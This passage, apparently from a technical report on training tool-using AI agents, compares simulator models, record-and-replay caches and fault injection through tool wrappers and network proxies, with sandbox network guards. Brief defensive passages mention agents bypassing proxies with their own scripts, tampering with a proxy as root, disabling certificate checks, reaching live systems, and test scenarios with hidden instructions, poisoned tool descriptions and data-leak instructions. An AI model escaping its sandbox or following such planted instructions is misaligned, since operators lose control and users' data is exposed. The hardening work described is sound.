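| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator calls | 8,192 | 92,160 |
| Tokens read | 12.3 million | 138 million |
| Tokens written | 2.5 million | 28 million |
| Time on one accelerator | 37 minutes | 6.9 hours |

The typical case adds up to about 79 accelerator-hours over the 128 steps of the *ParaAgent* run. In the paper's tests, the trained agent generates roughly 1,260 tokens per task, or 2.6 million for 2,048 rollouts. The simulator therefore generates about as much text as the agent, using a model three and a half times as large.

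A cache that answered half the calls would reduce the 37 minutes to about 18. The shared table of Lyu and colleagues doesn't save calls, because the model has to read the table to find a match. They describe the matching as free, since it happens in the same model call as the response, but the table still makes the prompt longer. At an assumed 150 tokens per entry, 30 entries add 4,500 tokens, three times the prompt length assumed above. Their simulator partly offsets this by using only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Serving software can also reuse its work on unchanged parts of the prompt.

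The agent also has to wait for the model to generate each response. At 40 tokens a second, a 300-token response takes 7.5 seconds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for the live web search API that Ren and colleagues measured. Four calls in sequence add half a minute to the rollout. If the tool has a ten-second time limit, a busy simulator will exceed it and cause accidental timeouts that the agent can't distinguish from the injected ones.

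## Recording real APIs and replaying the responses

Before training, record-and-replay software saves each request to a live service together with the response, so nobody has to code or simulate the service's behaviour. During training, it looks up the agent's request and returns the stored response if it finds a match. This is fast, and every rollout in a group gets the same response to the same request. However, agents in training also send requests that nobody recorded.

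### Capturing and cleaning the traffic

A tool wrapper or an intercepting proxy can record the responses. A proxy also captures status codes, headers and timing, which an engineer needs to reproduce a real rate-limit error. Choosing which requests to make is harder, because the developers have to predict what an agent will request before they have trained it.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected data for the MirrorAPI simulator by making 200 calls per API, with up to three attempts each. A language model invented usage scenarios for each API and wrote requests to fit them, so the requests may have little to do with any particular training task. *MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead had a stronger model attempt every training task five times and recorded its tool calls. *CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) built its cache entirely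 from existing collections of trajectories, extracting 40,850 recorded calls to 1,185 tools.

A raw recording of the booking task would contain the developer's API key, session cookies and the passenger's name and card number. The software should replace these with placeholders before it saves anything, and it has to use the same placeholder for the same value. If a session token had one placeholder in a response and another in the later requests that must repeat it, the link between the response and those requests would break. The software also has to make the same replacements in the agent's requests during training, or a request with a real name will never match a recording with a placeholder.

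The engineer should also block the sandbox's access to the real network during replay and log any attempts to reach it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system that records and replays agent runs, reports a test in which the replay used stored responses for the model but not for the tools. The replayed program tried to contact the real remote machine and timed out. In a fault-training run, that timeout would look like an injected one. With the log, the engineer can find calls that the replay doesn't cover before training starts.

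### Matching a request to a recording

To find a recording, the software reduces each request to a lookup key. It sorts the parameters, converts dates and airport codes to one format, and drops fields that change on every call, such as timestamps. If the tool generates a new idempotency key for every request, the software must drop that too, or no booking request will match. Replay can fail entirely if these details are wrong. Islam and colleagues report that a fix to their cache raised the share of exact matches from 1% to 50%.

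The date the agent sees also has to stay fixed at the time of the recording. Otherwise, an agent that looks for a flight "tomorrow" in October will ask for a date that a recording from May doesn't contain.

Free-text searches are harder to match to a recording, because people and models can phrase the same question in many ways. If the recording contains a search for "direct flights Lisbon Berlin 14 May", a later search for the same flights may use different words. A simple way to compare two queries is word overlap (Jaccard similarity), the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

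| Agent's query | Same question as the recording? | Exact match? | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct flights from Lisbon to Berlin on 14 May | Yes | No | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| direct flights Lisbon Berlin 15 May | No | No | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| direct flights Berlin Lisbon 14 May | No | No | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The first query is a sensible search that only adds three small words, but it doesn't match under a strict key, so the result is a replay miss. A threshold loose enough to match it also matches the second query, and the agent gets fares for the wrong day. The third query reverses the direction of travel but has perfect overlap. Ignoring "from", "to" and "on" would fix the first query but not the other two. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, handle rewording better, but changing the date by one day may barely affect the score.

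Replaying the wrong recording does more harm than finding no match, because the agent gets a normal-looking response to a request it didn't make. Nobody scheduled this fault, and engineers can't identify it from the logs. Where a tool has separate fields for cities and dates, the engineer can require exact matches on those fields and allow loose matching only on free text.

### What a miss returns

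The software can forward a request that has no recorded response to the live service. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes a search agent that works this way, with a shared cache of normalised search requests that the developers refresh periodically. The agent gets a real answer, but forwarded requests are subject to the live service's fees, delays and rate limits.

*MM-VeriAgent*, which also falls back on live tools, trains an agent to check posts for misinformation. The agent only chooses which of nine tools to run, and each tool always takes the same input from the post, so there are nine possible calls per post. Few services have so small a set of possible requests. With five recording rollouts per post, the cache had a response for every call in training, so the live tools weren't needed, and the rollout time fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

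The cache in *CacheRL* returns something for almost every call. If it has no exact match, it returns the result of a similar call, or if there is none, any stored result from the same tool. About 17% of calls got the result of a similar call, and 33% got an arbitrary result from the same tool. An agent that asks for the weather in Tokyo may therefore get another city's weather.

Islam and colleagues adjust the reward to allow for this. A language model's judgement of the final answer counts for 60% of the reward when every call in the rollout matched exactly, but only 10% when at least one call got an arbitrary result. The rest depends on rules about form, such as whether the tool names are valid. Performance dropped by 17.2% without the adjustment. However, the adjustment creates a new problem for fault training, because when the tools return nonsense, the agent gets most of its reward for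 well-formed calls, whether or not it noticed the nonsense.

A model can also write the missing response. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, gives a simulator model the eight most similar recorded calls as examples. It saves the simulated responses in a separate file from the real ones, and engineers can later send the missed requests to the live service. The remaining option is to return an error, as *Firefly* does for many of its calls.

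### How Firefly built its recordings

Lu and colleagues collected about 3,000 servers from Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers. Roughly 900 of them offered at least one tool. A language model then removed servers that kept state between calls, required a login, described their parameters unclearly or offered only trivial tools. This left 240 servers with 993 tools.

The rules on state and logins make replay possible, but they also rule out failures such as expired credentials and half-finished bookings.

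A language model then called chains of related tools on the live servers. To guide it, the team mapped which tools could use another tool's output, because an early trial without this map produced almost only single lookups. After these calls, a model wrote tasks whose answers appear in the recorded responses. One task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first and how many years apart they were, which can be answered from two recorded domain lookups. A model-based check reduced 9,275 candidate tasks to 5,144.

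Lu and colleagues describe the recorded answers as correct by construction, but in their own audit of 50 accepted tasks, human reviewers found that tool outputs supported every part of the answer in only 80%. The pass rate was 78% when unclear tasks and tasks with several defensible answers also counted as failures. If the sample is typical, a correct agent could lose its reward in a fair number of tasks even when no fault is injected.

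The matcher works in two stages. A rule-based search first looks for an identical recorded request and returns its response unchanged. If it finds only similar requests, it passes the closest ones to a language model, which can do one of the following:

- return a recorded response, if the two requests mean the same thing (for example, they differ only in a plural)
- write a new response based on the recorded ones, if a minor detail differs, such as CSV instead of JSON
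- return a tool error, if the meaning differs

A model can distinguish 14 May from 15 May as different days, which a word count cannot do. The search also ranks the recorded calls on which the task's answer is based above other recordings, so the responses stay consistent with the answer the verifier expects.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 4,944 tasks and kept 200 for testing. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to the 42.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger commercial model. Training by imitating another Claude model's correct solutions reached 38.5%, only three points lower. The model trained with reinforcement learning also improved in environments that run as code. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, for example, it rose from 36.5% to 52.5%. As with the simulators, none of these tests measures recovery from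 faults.

### Why a third of the calls failed

Lu and colleagues report what happened to 124,765 tool calls in 16 evaluations, which covered the original model and 15 stages of its training.

| What the agent received | Share of calls | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The response to an identical recorded request | 33.1% | 41,300 |
| A recorded response chosen by the language model | 18.4% | 23,000 |
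| A new response written by the language model | 13.8% | 17,200 |
| A tool error | 34.7% | 43,300 |

Of the responses that weren't errors, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones, which is good fidelity. But more than a third of the agent's calls returned errors. If each evaluation ran 16 rollouts of all 200 test tasks, an average rollout had 2.4 calls, about 0.85 of which failed. Almost all the rejections came from the language model, because the rule-based search nearly always found something similar.

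The breakdown covers evaluation, and errors may have been somewhat less common in training. During training, 42.2% of calls matched a recording exactly and the other 57.8% went to the language model. If the model rejected the same proportion of these calls as in the evaluations, about 30% of all training calls ended in an error, six times the rate that *ParaAgent* lists for deliberate errors.

### What misses may teach an agent

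These errors are not in any fault plan, and they differ from real outages. A real server can time out on any request, and sending the same request again often works. A replay miss occurs when the agent makes a request that was not recorded, so repeating the request will usually produce another miss, and changing it works better. An agent trained in this environment may therefore learn to respond to errors by going back to the kinds of requests that were recorded. In deployment, it would then abandon a good request because of a brief outage.

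This is an inference, since Lu and colleagues did not measure how their agent's reaction to errors changed during training, but the error rates make it plausible. If an engineer injects temporary faults into 5% of calls and the matcher rejects 34.7% of the rest, about 38% of all calls return an error, and a retry can fix only about one in eight of those errors.

Lu and colleagues discuss a related risk, that the errors may teach the agent to keep to paths the recording already covers. They had a language model compare each evaluation call with the recorded ones. In successful rollouts, about 24% of calls deviated from the recorded path, including 13.8% in a major way. In failed rollouts, 66.8% deviated in a major way. They conclude that alternative paths can succeed and that the errors mostly affect wrong calls, such as searches for the wrong entity. The untrained model shows the same link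 between deviation and failure, so they argue that the errors don't selectively shape the trained agent.

The figures are also consistent with the agent learning the lesson an engineer would want to avoid. If an agent leaves the recorded path, gets an error, returns to the path and succeeds, its rollout also counts as a success with a deviation. If another agent has a valid plan that the recording doesn't cover, its errors and eventual failure add to the 66.8%. The result for the untrained model doesn't settle whether agents learn this lesson, because if errors already followed deviations at the start, the agent could learn that pattern from the first training step.

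A direct test would inject brief outages into requests on the recorded path, before and after training, and count how often the agent repeats the failed request and how often it changes it instead. An engineer can also give misses their own wording, such as "no data available for this request", so that they don't resemble a server error. The trainer can leave out rollouts in which a miss probably decided the outcome, although this wastes the compute used to generate them.

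### MTA-Agent's cache for search tools

*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded responses to avoid paying for web searches during training. Its agents answer questions about images by searching and reading over several rounds. The cache covers web search, a page reader, image search, reverse image search and a tool that extracts text from images. Most of the cached responses were left over from writing the training questions and from earlier training runs.

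The lookup key combines the agent's query with the question the agent is trying to answer, because some stored responses are summaries written for that question. During training, the software compares the agent's request with the stored keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It returns the response with the closest key if the similarity exceeds 0.75, and a tool error otherwise. If the comparison includes the question, different searches for the same question share much of their text, so the agent could easily get the results of a search it didn't make.

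Misses can also cut a rollout short, because the agent's program ends the search after two failed calls in a row and requires a final answer. An agent that makes two unrecorded calls in a row must therefore answer with whatever it has found so far, which may further discourage exploration.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on replayed responses raised its average score on six benchmarks from 36.58% to 46.34%. Training with live tools raised it to 48.66%, so replay achieved about four-fifths of the gain from live training. Replay was slightly ahead on one benchmark, MMSearch-Plus. The largest gap was on the team's own test set, where the replay-trained model answered 27 of 178 questions correctly and the live-trained model answered 37, though this difference could partly be chance.

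Peng and colleagues also point out that replay beat live-tool training on questions from two older datasets, which scored 44.06%. The training questions differed as well as the tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

### Replaying writes and adding faults

Replay suits search engines, page readers and other services that an agent only reads from. It fails when a write must change later reads. After an agent makes a booking, for example, replay can return an outdated itinerary. Adding a version number to the key, as in the simulator's cache, prevents this, but a pure recording then has no response to return, because it may have captured the itinerary that followed one particular booking but not the one that follows this agent's booking.

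The recording would need an entry for every history that an agent might create. With only ten possible calls, there are 100,000 sequences of five. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a cache that reuses a stored result only if the whole sequence of earlier calls is the same, and otherwise runs the calls in a sandbox. That works for tools that run inside the sandbox, but a live airline's booking system can't be copied and reset to an earlier state. For services that accept writes, recordings are more useful for building a mock service, whose tables can hold the recorded flights and fares while its code handles the bookings.

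Faults are easy to add to recordings of read-only requests. The sandbox finds the stored response, then checks the fault plan. To simulate a rate limit, it returns a 429, then delivers the stored response when the agent retries after the wait. To simulate partial data, it removes some of the recorded results. To simulate stale data, it can return an older recording of the same request.

If the sandbox injects a temporary fault before it checks for a recording, an agent may wait, retry correctly and still fail because the request has no recording. At the rejection rate in *Firefly*'s evaluations, this would happen to about a third of retries. Injecting faults only into requests that have a recording avoids the problem. It also means the agent meets errors on the expected route, which should weaken any association between errors and leaving that route.

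Recordings contain few real faults because teams delete them. Peng and colleagues discarded responses that contained markers such as "timeout" or "rate limit exceeded". Guo and colleagues removed most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of bad parameters. This is sensible for ordinary training, but the discarded responses show how real services word and format their errors, so they are worth storing separately if an engineer plans to inject faults.

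### What a recording costs

*MTA-Agent* reports generating 12,699 multi-step questions with an average of 9.3 tool calls each, or about 118,000 calls. Training ran for 100 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, which makes 51,200 rollouts. At two to four tool calls per rollout, live training would take roughly 102,000 to 205,000 calls.

One recording therefore takes about as many calls as one live training run, or somewhat fewer. It saves money if the team trains several times or, as in this case, has to make the calls anyway to write the questions. At an assumed price of $5 per 1,000 calls, the recording would cost about $590. With a limit of 100 calls a minute, it would take about 20 hours. At 50 kilobytes per response, it would occupy about 6 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

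Unusable calls can raise the total considerably. Guo and colleagues made 200 calls for each API, which comes to 1.5 million if they did this for all 7,500 APIs in their dataset. The dataset contains only 95,872 request-response pairs, including some that a model made up.

Model use can cost far more than the API calls. Lu and colleagues spent about $47,000 on a language model that explored the tools and wrote and checked the tasks, or roughly $9 per finished task. Song and colleagues report 6 cents per scenario for their coded environments. Replay in *Firefly* also requires inference, because more than half of the training calls went to the language model in the matcher.

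Getting permission may be a bigger obstacle than any of these costs. A provider's terms may forbid customers to store responses or train models on them, and privacy law may apply to responses about real people. A team has to check both for every service, which takes a lot of work for a library of 240 servers. Publishing a recording, as *Firefly* and *MTA-Agent* did, lets other teams repeat the training, but it may need broader permission than internal use. Recordings also go out of date, so the team has to repeat part of the work when the services change.

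## Injecting faults at a tool wrapper or a network proxy

Mock services, simulator models and recordings all supply the responses of a working service. An engineer can simulate a failure with a tool wrapper, which changes the Python object that `book` returns, or with an intercepting proxy, which changes the HTTP response before the tool's code interprets it.

### Rules around a tool function

Google offers a wrapper of this kind in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the library can run a function before each tool call, and that function can return a result in place of the tool's. An engineer gives it a list of rules for each tool. For the booking tool, the rules might be:

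```python
ToolSimulationConfig(
    tool_name="book",
    injection_configs=[
        InjectionConfig(
            match_args={"flight": "LB101"},
            injected_response={"status": 409, "error": "sold out"}),
        InjectionConfig(
            injected_error=InjectedError(
                error_message="Booking service unavailable.",
                injected_http_error_code=503),
            random_seed=7, injection_probability=0.2),
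    ])
```

The software checks the rules in order. The first applies only to flight LB101, which is always sold out. The second fails 20% of all other bookings, and the seed makes the random draws repeatable. The agent receives the code 503 and the message as a small dictionary. If two rules match the same calls and each has a probability of 20%, the second fires on only 16% of calls, because the software checks it only on the 80% that the first lets through.

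The function runs before the tool, so an injected error always leaves the service's state unchanged. These rules therefore can't produce the after-write timeout, which requires code that runs after the tool. They can delay only injected responses, by up to 120 seconds, so the engineer has to write the correct answer by hand to make it arrive late.

### Which faults agents handle badly

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses the same insertion point to measure how agents respond to different faults. The software sits between the agent and an MCP server, so one component covers every tool on that server. It first runs the agent normally and stores each response under the tool's name, arguments and call number. It then repeats the task with the stored responses, changing one of them. If the agent now behaves differently, the fault is the likely cause. An optional third run repeats the fault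 with a proposed fix.

The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents built on four models.

| Family | Average passes out of 10, by fault type | Family average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool execution | Timeout 8.6, server error 9.4, permission denied 8.8, changed field names 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Data quality | Stale value 5.0, contradictory values 5.2, answer to a different question 4.6, empty result 4.2 | 4.8 |
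| Security | Hidden instruction 10.0, poisoned tool description 9.2, false claim 9.8, instruction to leak data 7.8 | 9.2 |

To pass a tool-execution or data-quality scenario, an agent mainly had to notice the problem and avoid inventing a result. In one scenario, the tool returned the 2011 census figure in response to a question about India's current population. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

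These results suggest that silent faults are the better use of training compute. If each of eight rollouts passed independently at the average rate for its fault family, about half of the rollout groups with a tool-execution fault would be all passes and contribute nothing to the update, compared with under 1% of the groups with a data-quality fault. This estimate is crude because real tasks vary in difficulty. Three of the four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves. The counts are also noisy. The weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3, passed five permission scenarios in the main comparison but only three in a rerun used as the baseline for testing fixes.

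A wrapper suits silent faults because it receives the result as a structured object and can replace a single value. A proxy has to decode the response body, change it and encode it again.

One fix, a second wrapper that retried failed calls, raised the Llama agent's passes on timeouts from three to ten. The agent's passes on stale data stayed at three or four with every fix tested. Passes on permission errors also rose from three to ten, which is suspicious because retrying a call doesn't grant the missing permission. AgentCheck attaches the fault to one numbered call, so the retry probably counted as the next call and got the normal response. Attaching the fault to the tool or the account instead would make the refusal last.

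### Delays, aborts, resets and truncated responses

Envoy is an open-source proxy that many companies run between their services. Envoy's *Fault Injection* describes a filter that can delay a request, abort it with a chosen status code or slow down the response. An engineer can apply the filter to a percentage of requests, to one destination or to requests with a particular header.

Shopify's *Toxiproxy* works a level lower, on TCP connections, which carry bytes in both directions without interpreting them. It can delay the data, reset the connection or close it after a set number of bytes.

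| Fault | What the proxy does | What the tool's code receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Holds the data for a set time | A late response, or a timeout if the tool's limit is shorter |
| Abort | Returns a status such as 503 itself | An ordinary HTTP response with an error code |
| Reset | Breaks the connection abruptly | A "connection reset" error |
| Truncation | Closes the connection partway through the response | An incomplete response that may not parse |

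In a worked example, Envoy's *Fault Injection Filter* delays half of all requests by three seconds, and every request still succeeds. If the tool had a two-second timeout, the same setting would make half of them time out.

Toxiproxy can produce both kinds of booking timeout without changes to the mock's code. It can block data on its way to the service, which causes the before-write timeout, or on its way back, which causes the after-write one.

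Toxiproxy applies a fault's probability to each connection, not each request, and many HTTP clients send several requests over one connection. If each rollout keeps a single connection open, a 20% setting affects every call in a fifth of the rollouts and none in the rest. An engineer who wants each call to have a 20% chance of failing needs a proxy that can distinguish individual requests, such as Envoy.

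An Envoy abort can also be easy to recognise. In *Fault injection*, a guide to the kgateway network gateway, the injected 503 arrives with the text "fault filter abort". *Envoy Abort Traffic*, from the fault-testing vendor Steadybit, says that the filter's text can't be changed, so Steadybit overrides the response at the gateway.

### Certificates for encrypted traffic

Most web services use TLS, which encrypts traffic and lets the client check the server's identity. The client accepts a server's certificate only if a trusted authority has signed it. A proxy that reads or answers encrypted requests therefore has to present its own certificate. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains how this open-source proxy acts as its own authority and generates a certificate for each site as needed. Programs in the sandbox accept these certificates only if the engineer has configured them to trust that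 authority.

The engineer may have to add the proxy's certificate authority in several places. mitmproxy's documentation has separate instructions for Ubuntu, Firefox, Chrome and Java, among others. If the engineer updates the operating system's list of authorities but forgets Java's, every encrypted request from a Java program fails, and retrying doesn't help. An agent could get around this by switching off certificate checks. If it then completed the task, training would reinforce switching them off, which is dangerous in deployment.

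mitmproxy creates a new authority the first time it runs. If every sandbox started a fresh copy, each copy would have a different authority, and none would match the certificate in the sandbox image. The engineer has to create one authority in advance, give it to every copy and keep its private key where the agent can't read it. By default, mitmproxy also contacts the real server to copy details from its certificate. In a sandbox with no route to that server, the engineer has to turn this option off.

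Some applications accept only particular certificates, a practice called pinning, and reject the proxy's. mitmproxy can pass their traffic through, but then it can't read or change their requests. Some services also require a certificate from the client, so the proxy needs a copy of the client's certificate and key.

Toxiproxy can delay or cut an encrypted connection without reading it, so it doesn't need a certificate authority. But if the tool connects to Toxiproxy under a local address, the airline's certificate won't match that address, so the engineer has to map the airline's hostname to the proxy. If the engineer can change the service address in the tool's settings, it is simpler to point the tool at an unencrypted mock inside the sandbox.

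### How a 503 disappears

Suppose the booking tool uses a client library that retries the way Boto3, Amazon's Python library for calling its cloud services, does. According to AWS's *Retries*, Boto3 by default makes up to five attempts and waits longer after each failure. The errors it retries include 503s. An engineer sets the proxy to answer the first booking request with a 503 and forward the rest.

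When the agent calls the tool, the library sends the request and the proxy returns the 503. The library recognises the code, waits briefly and retries. This time the proxy forwards the request, the mock airline books the seat, and the tool returns a confirmation. The agent sees an ordinary booking that took slightly longer, so the injected fault appears in the proxy's log but not in the trajectory.

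If the proxy answers all five attempts with a 503, the library raises an exception, and the agent sees whatever message the tool's code produces from it. urllib3's *Exceptions and Warnings*, which documents a common Python library for HTTP requests, lists the wording "too many 503 error responses" for this case. Unless the tool's code recovers the original response, the agent doesn't see the engineer's message or a Retry-After header. If the waits between attempts add up to 14 seconds and the tool has a ten-second limit, the agent sees a timeout instead, even though the engineer injected only 503s.

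Retries also reduce how often the agent sees a fault. If the proxy fails each request independently with probability *p* and the library makes up to *n* attempts, the agent sees an error with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Requests the proxy fails | Calls that fail without library retries | With up to 3 attempts | With up to 5 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
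| 55% | 55% | 17% | 5% |

An engineer who wants the agent to see errors in 5% of its tool calls would have to make the proxy fail 55% of requests. The proxy would then log about 1.2 faults per tool call, or 23 for each fault the agent sees. Anyone who used that log to measure how well the agent handles faults would mostly be measuring how well the library handles them.

The library can even cause a double booking. Suppose the proxy forwards the booking and then drops the response. Boto3 treats this kind of timeout as retryable too, so a similar library would send the booking again, and an airline without idempotency keys would make a second reservation. The documentation in urllib3's source code warns that a request may already have had side effects when such an error occurs. The agent receives one normal confirmation, but a strict verifier finds two tickets and gives no reward. To recover,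 the agent would have to check the itinerary after an apparent success.

In a newer Amazon library, still in developer preview, the behaviour also depends on earlier calls. As AWS describes it, each client starts with 500 tokens, and a retry after a 503 uses 14. During a complete outage, each failed call makes two retries and uses 28 tokens, so after 18 failed calls the client can no longer retry. A brief fault that the library would have hidden at the start then reaches the agent. A single rollout may never make that many failed calls, but if many rollouts share a client, an outage in some of them changes which faults reach the agents in the others. This library also ignores the standard Retry-After header and waits at most 50 milliseconds before its first retry of a 503.

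A wrapper around `book` skips all of this. The agent sees every brief 503, including those the library would hide in deployment, and learns to retry them itself. During a real outage, the two layers of retries multiply. If the agent calls the tool four times and the library makes five attempts per call, they send 20 requests to a service that may already be overloaded.

Turning off the library's retries during training makes every injected fault visible, but it also makes the tool behave differently than it does in deployment. It is better to keep the deployed settings and log how many retries each call took. Boto3 includes the number in a `RetryAttempts` field, which the tool's code can save.

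Envoy can also read fault instructions from request headers. The tool's code can add a header that triggers a 503, and the library will normally resend it with every retry, so the whole call fails as planned. Envoy's documentation warns against giving untrusted clients this control, so the tool should run where the agent can't modify it, and the engineer should remove these headers from any other traffic.

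### What the two methods cost

| | Tool wrapper | Intercepting proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | One wrapper for generic errors, more for each tool's silent faults | One shared component, with rules for each service |
| Client-library retries | Skipped | Included |
| Requests from the agent's own scripts | Missed | Covered, if the sandbox has no other route out |
| Encrypted traffic | No extra work | Certificates, or faults that don't require reading the traffic |
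| Databases and other non-HTTP services | Works | Needs a proxy for that protocol or for TCP |
| Tools that don't use a network | Works | Doesn't work |

Writing separate code for each tool takes a lot of engineering time in a large library. At half an hour per tool, an engineer would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly ten years, to decide which value should go stale in each of 35,000 tools and write the change. A language model would have to write most of that code. A network proxy, however, can't intercept calls in many coded environments, because they consist of Python functions that the agent's program calls directly. An engineer would first have to put those functions behind a network interface.

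Shopify reports that Toxiproxy adds under 100 microseconds of delay per connection when no faults are active, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. Toxiproxy also handles databases such as MySQL and Redis, whose traffic isn't HTTP.

Shopify recommends running one Toxiproxy for all applications. This suits an ordinary test suite, but sharing is harder in training because each rollout needs its own faults. A shared Toxiproxy would need a separate port for every rollout and service, or 10,240 ports for 2,048 rollouts with five services each. If it crashed, every rollout would lose all its services, and to the agents the crash would look like an injected outage. Running a proxy in each sandbox limits a crash to one rollout but adds thousands of processes.

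Envoy can cap the number of simultaneous faults to protect a busy proxy. Once it reaches the cap, it skips further faults and counts how many it skipped. A rollout can then miss its planned fault because faults in other rollouts have used up the cap, so the engineer should set the cap well above the expected peak and check that the count of skipped faults stays at zero.

### Blocking every other route

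An agent with a terminal can bypass the wrapper by sending requests from its own script. It can also bypass a proxy if the sandbox only has a setting that tells programs to use one. To prevent this, the engineer needs network rules that block every other route out of the sandbox. The proxy must also refuse every destination that isn't on its allowlist, because agents under test or training reached live systems in 2026.

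The evaluation tools described above, by contrast, can let calls reach real services. ADK's simulator lets any tool that isn't in its configuration run normally. The names have to match exactly, so a typo could send practice bookings to the real airline. AgentCheck can make live calls when an agent leaves the recorded path, and Mazumder and Lia advise developers to isolate tools that can do damage.

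*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of network rules in a service at Amazon that creates training sandboxes. An outbound guard blocks all traffic that leaves the sandbox, except replies to incoming connections. An inbound guard limits which machines can send commands to the sandbox. Special containers install both sets of rules before the sandbox starts, and the container that runs the agent's code can't change them.

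When sandboxes were created one at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the guards and 3.7 seconds with both. In a burst of 10,000 requests with both guards, half the sandboxes were usable after 154 seconds and all after 315. In three runs without guards, half were usable after 100 to 104 seconds and all after 237 to 282. The guarded burst was run only once, but the delay is small for a rollout that lasts several minutes.

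These guards block access to a proxy outside the sandbox, so an engineer who uses an outside proxy has to add an exception for its address. A proxy and a mock that both run inside the sandbox need no exception. However, the agent's code runs as root in Sandman, so it could tamper with a proxy in the same container.

The rules also need testing from inside the sandbox. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access and found that all six could reach the internet, because only a patched version of their software installed the rules. The software now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

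Blocking traffic can also change rewards. When Yan and colleagues denied outbound traffic, the reference solutions to 11 of 500 programming tasks got a different verdict. Before training, an engineer should therefore run each task's reference solution with the guards on. During training, the proxy should log refused requests and, as with replay misses, give them distinct wording so that they don't look like injected outages.

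## Making injected faults resemble real ones

An injected error that gets past the client library and reaches the agent can still train the wrong behavior. What the agent learns depends on the error's fault signature, which is the set of features the agent can observe: the fault's wording, codes, timing and duration, and which tools it affects. If an injected error differs from a real one in any of these, reinforcement learning can train the agent to respond to that difference.

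### What gives an artificial fault away

The quickest way to make the booking tool return a rate-limit error is to write one fixed sentence:

```
{"error": "Rate limit exceeded. Please try again."}
```

For an airline that allows 60 requests a minute, a realistic version might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 37
X-Request-Id: 7f3c9a1e
Content-Type: application/json

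{"errors": [{"code": "rate_limit_exceeded",
             "detail": "Limit of 60 requests per minute reached"}]}
```

The rules behind the two messages differ more than the text does.

| | Crude 429 | Realistic 429 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | A random draw on each call | The 61st request within a minute |
| Tools affected | The booking tool only | Every tool that uses the same account |
| Duration | Clears on the next call | Clears when the minute ends, 37 seconds later |
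| Wording | One sentence for every service | The airline's own format, with a new request identifier each time |
| Shortcut it allows | Call again at once | Always wait for the stated time |

The shortcut in the realistic version, waiting as long as the Retry-After header says, is a much better habit, but it still fails when a service sends no header or specifies an hour's wait and the user needs the result sooner. The engineer can weaken the habit by leaving the header out of some errors and making some waits too long to be worthwhile.

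A difference between an injected fault and a real one, such as an odd request identifier, does little harm unless it helps the agent predict which response will earn the reward. A fault's cause, scope and duration nearly always help it do so, so they should be made realistic before the wording. An agent whose account is blocked for 37 seconds still learns to wait when the error message is crude, but it learns not to wait if the fault clears at once, even if the message is a perfect copy of the airline's.

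Injecting faults at random also removes the link between errors and load. If every call has an independent 20% chance of failing, a retry works 80% of the time however long the agent waits, and sending fewer requests doesn't lower the failure rate. Injected errors can also wrongly report that a request is invalid. If a correct booking request gets an "invalid date" error, the agent learns to change a correct date or to ignore validation messages.

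A language model can tell how long a call took only from a timestamp or a clock in the sandbox, so it can miss that a "timeout" was instant. But if it runs the `date` command, it can easily spot a 30-second timeout that took five milliseconds. A simulated clock that jumps ahead by 30 seconds solves this without using any real time, provided that seat holds and rate limits follow the same clock. A delay that never varies, such as the 15 seconds in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, also makes an injected fault recognizable.

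Simulator models tend to produce crude errors. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, found that a baseline simulator returned generic error templates instead of each server's own codes and formats. The simulator prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* includes ready-made error sentences as examples, and a model is likely to copy them for every tool.

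The engineer should imitate only what the deployed tool would show the agent, leaving out any headers that its code discards.

### Collecting real errors

An engineer can collect real errors instead of inventing them. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks. The benchmarks' tools include MCP servers, web APIs, search systems and file tools. Of the 177,700 tool returns they logged, 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. A language model then sorted the errors into eight families by their wording.

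| Family | Share of mined errors | Injected share relative to mined share | Advice in *Agent-Reflex* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | 0.4 times | Retry with increasing waits, then switch endpoint |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | 0.7 times | Refresh credentials or escalate |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 0.9 times | Check whether the state changed, then retry |
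| Resource missing | 10.5% | 1.2 times | Check the identifier or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | 1.2 times | Correct the request |
| Generic execution failure | 8.3% | 1.5 times | Inspect the evidence before choosing |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | 2.8 times | Wait, send fewer requests or switch provider |
| Network connection | 0.3% | 42 times | Treat as temporary unless it recurs |

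The relative shares follow from the injection rule, which gives every family the same one-in-eight chance. If *o* is the tool's true return and *J* a function that replaces it with a failure, the agent receives

$$o' = \begin{cases} J(o) & \text{with probability } 0.2 \\ o & \text{with probability } 0.8 \end{cases}$$

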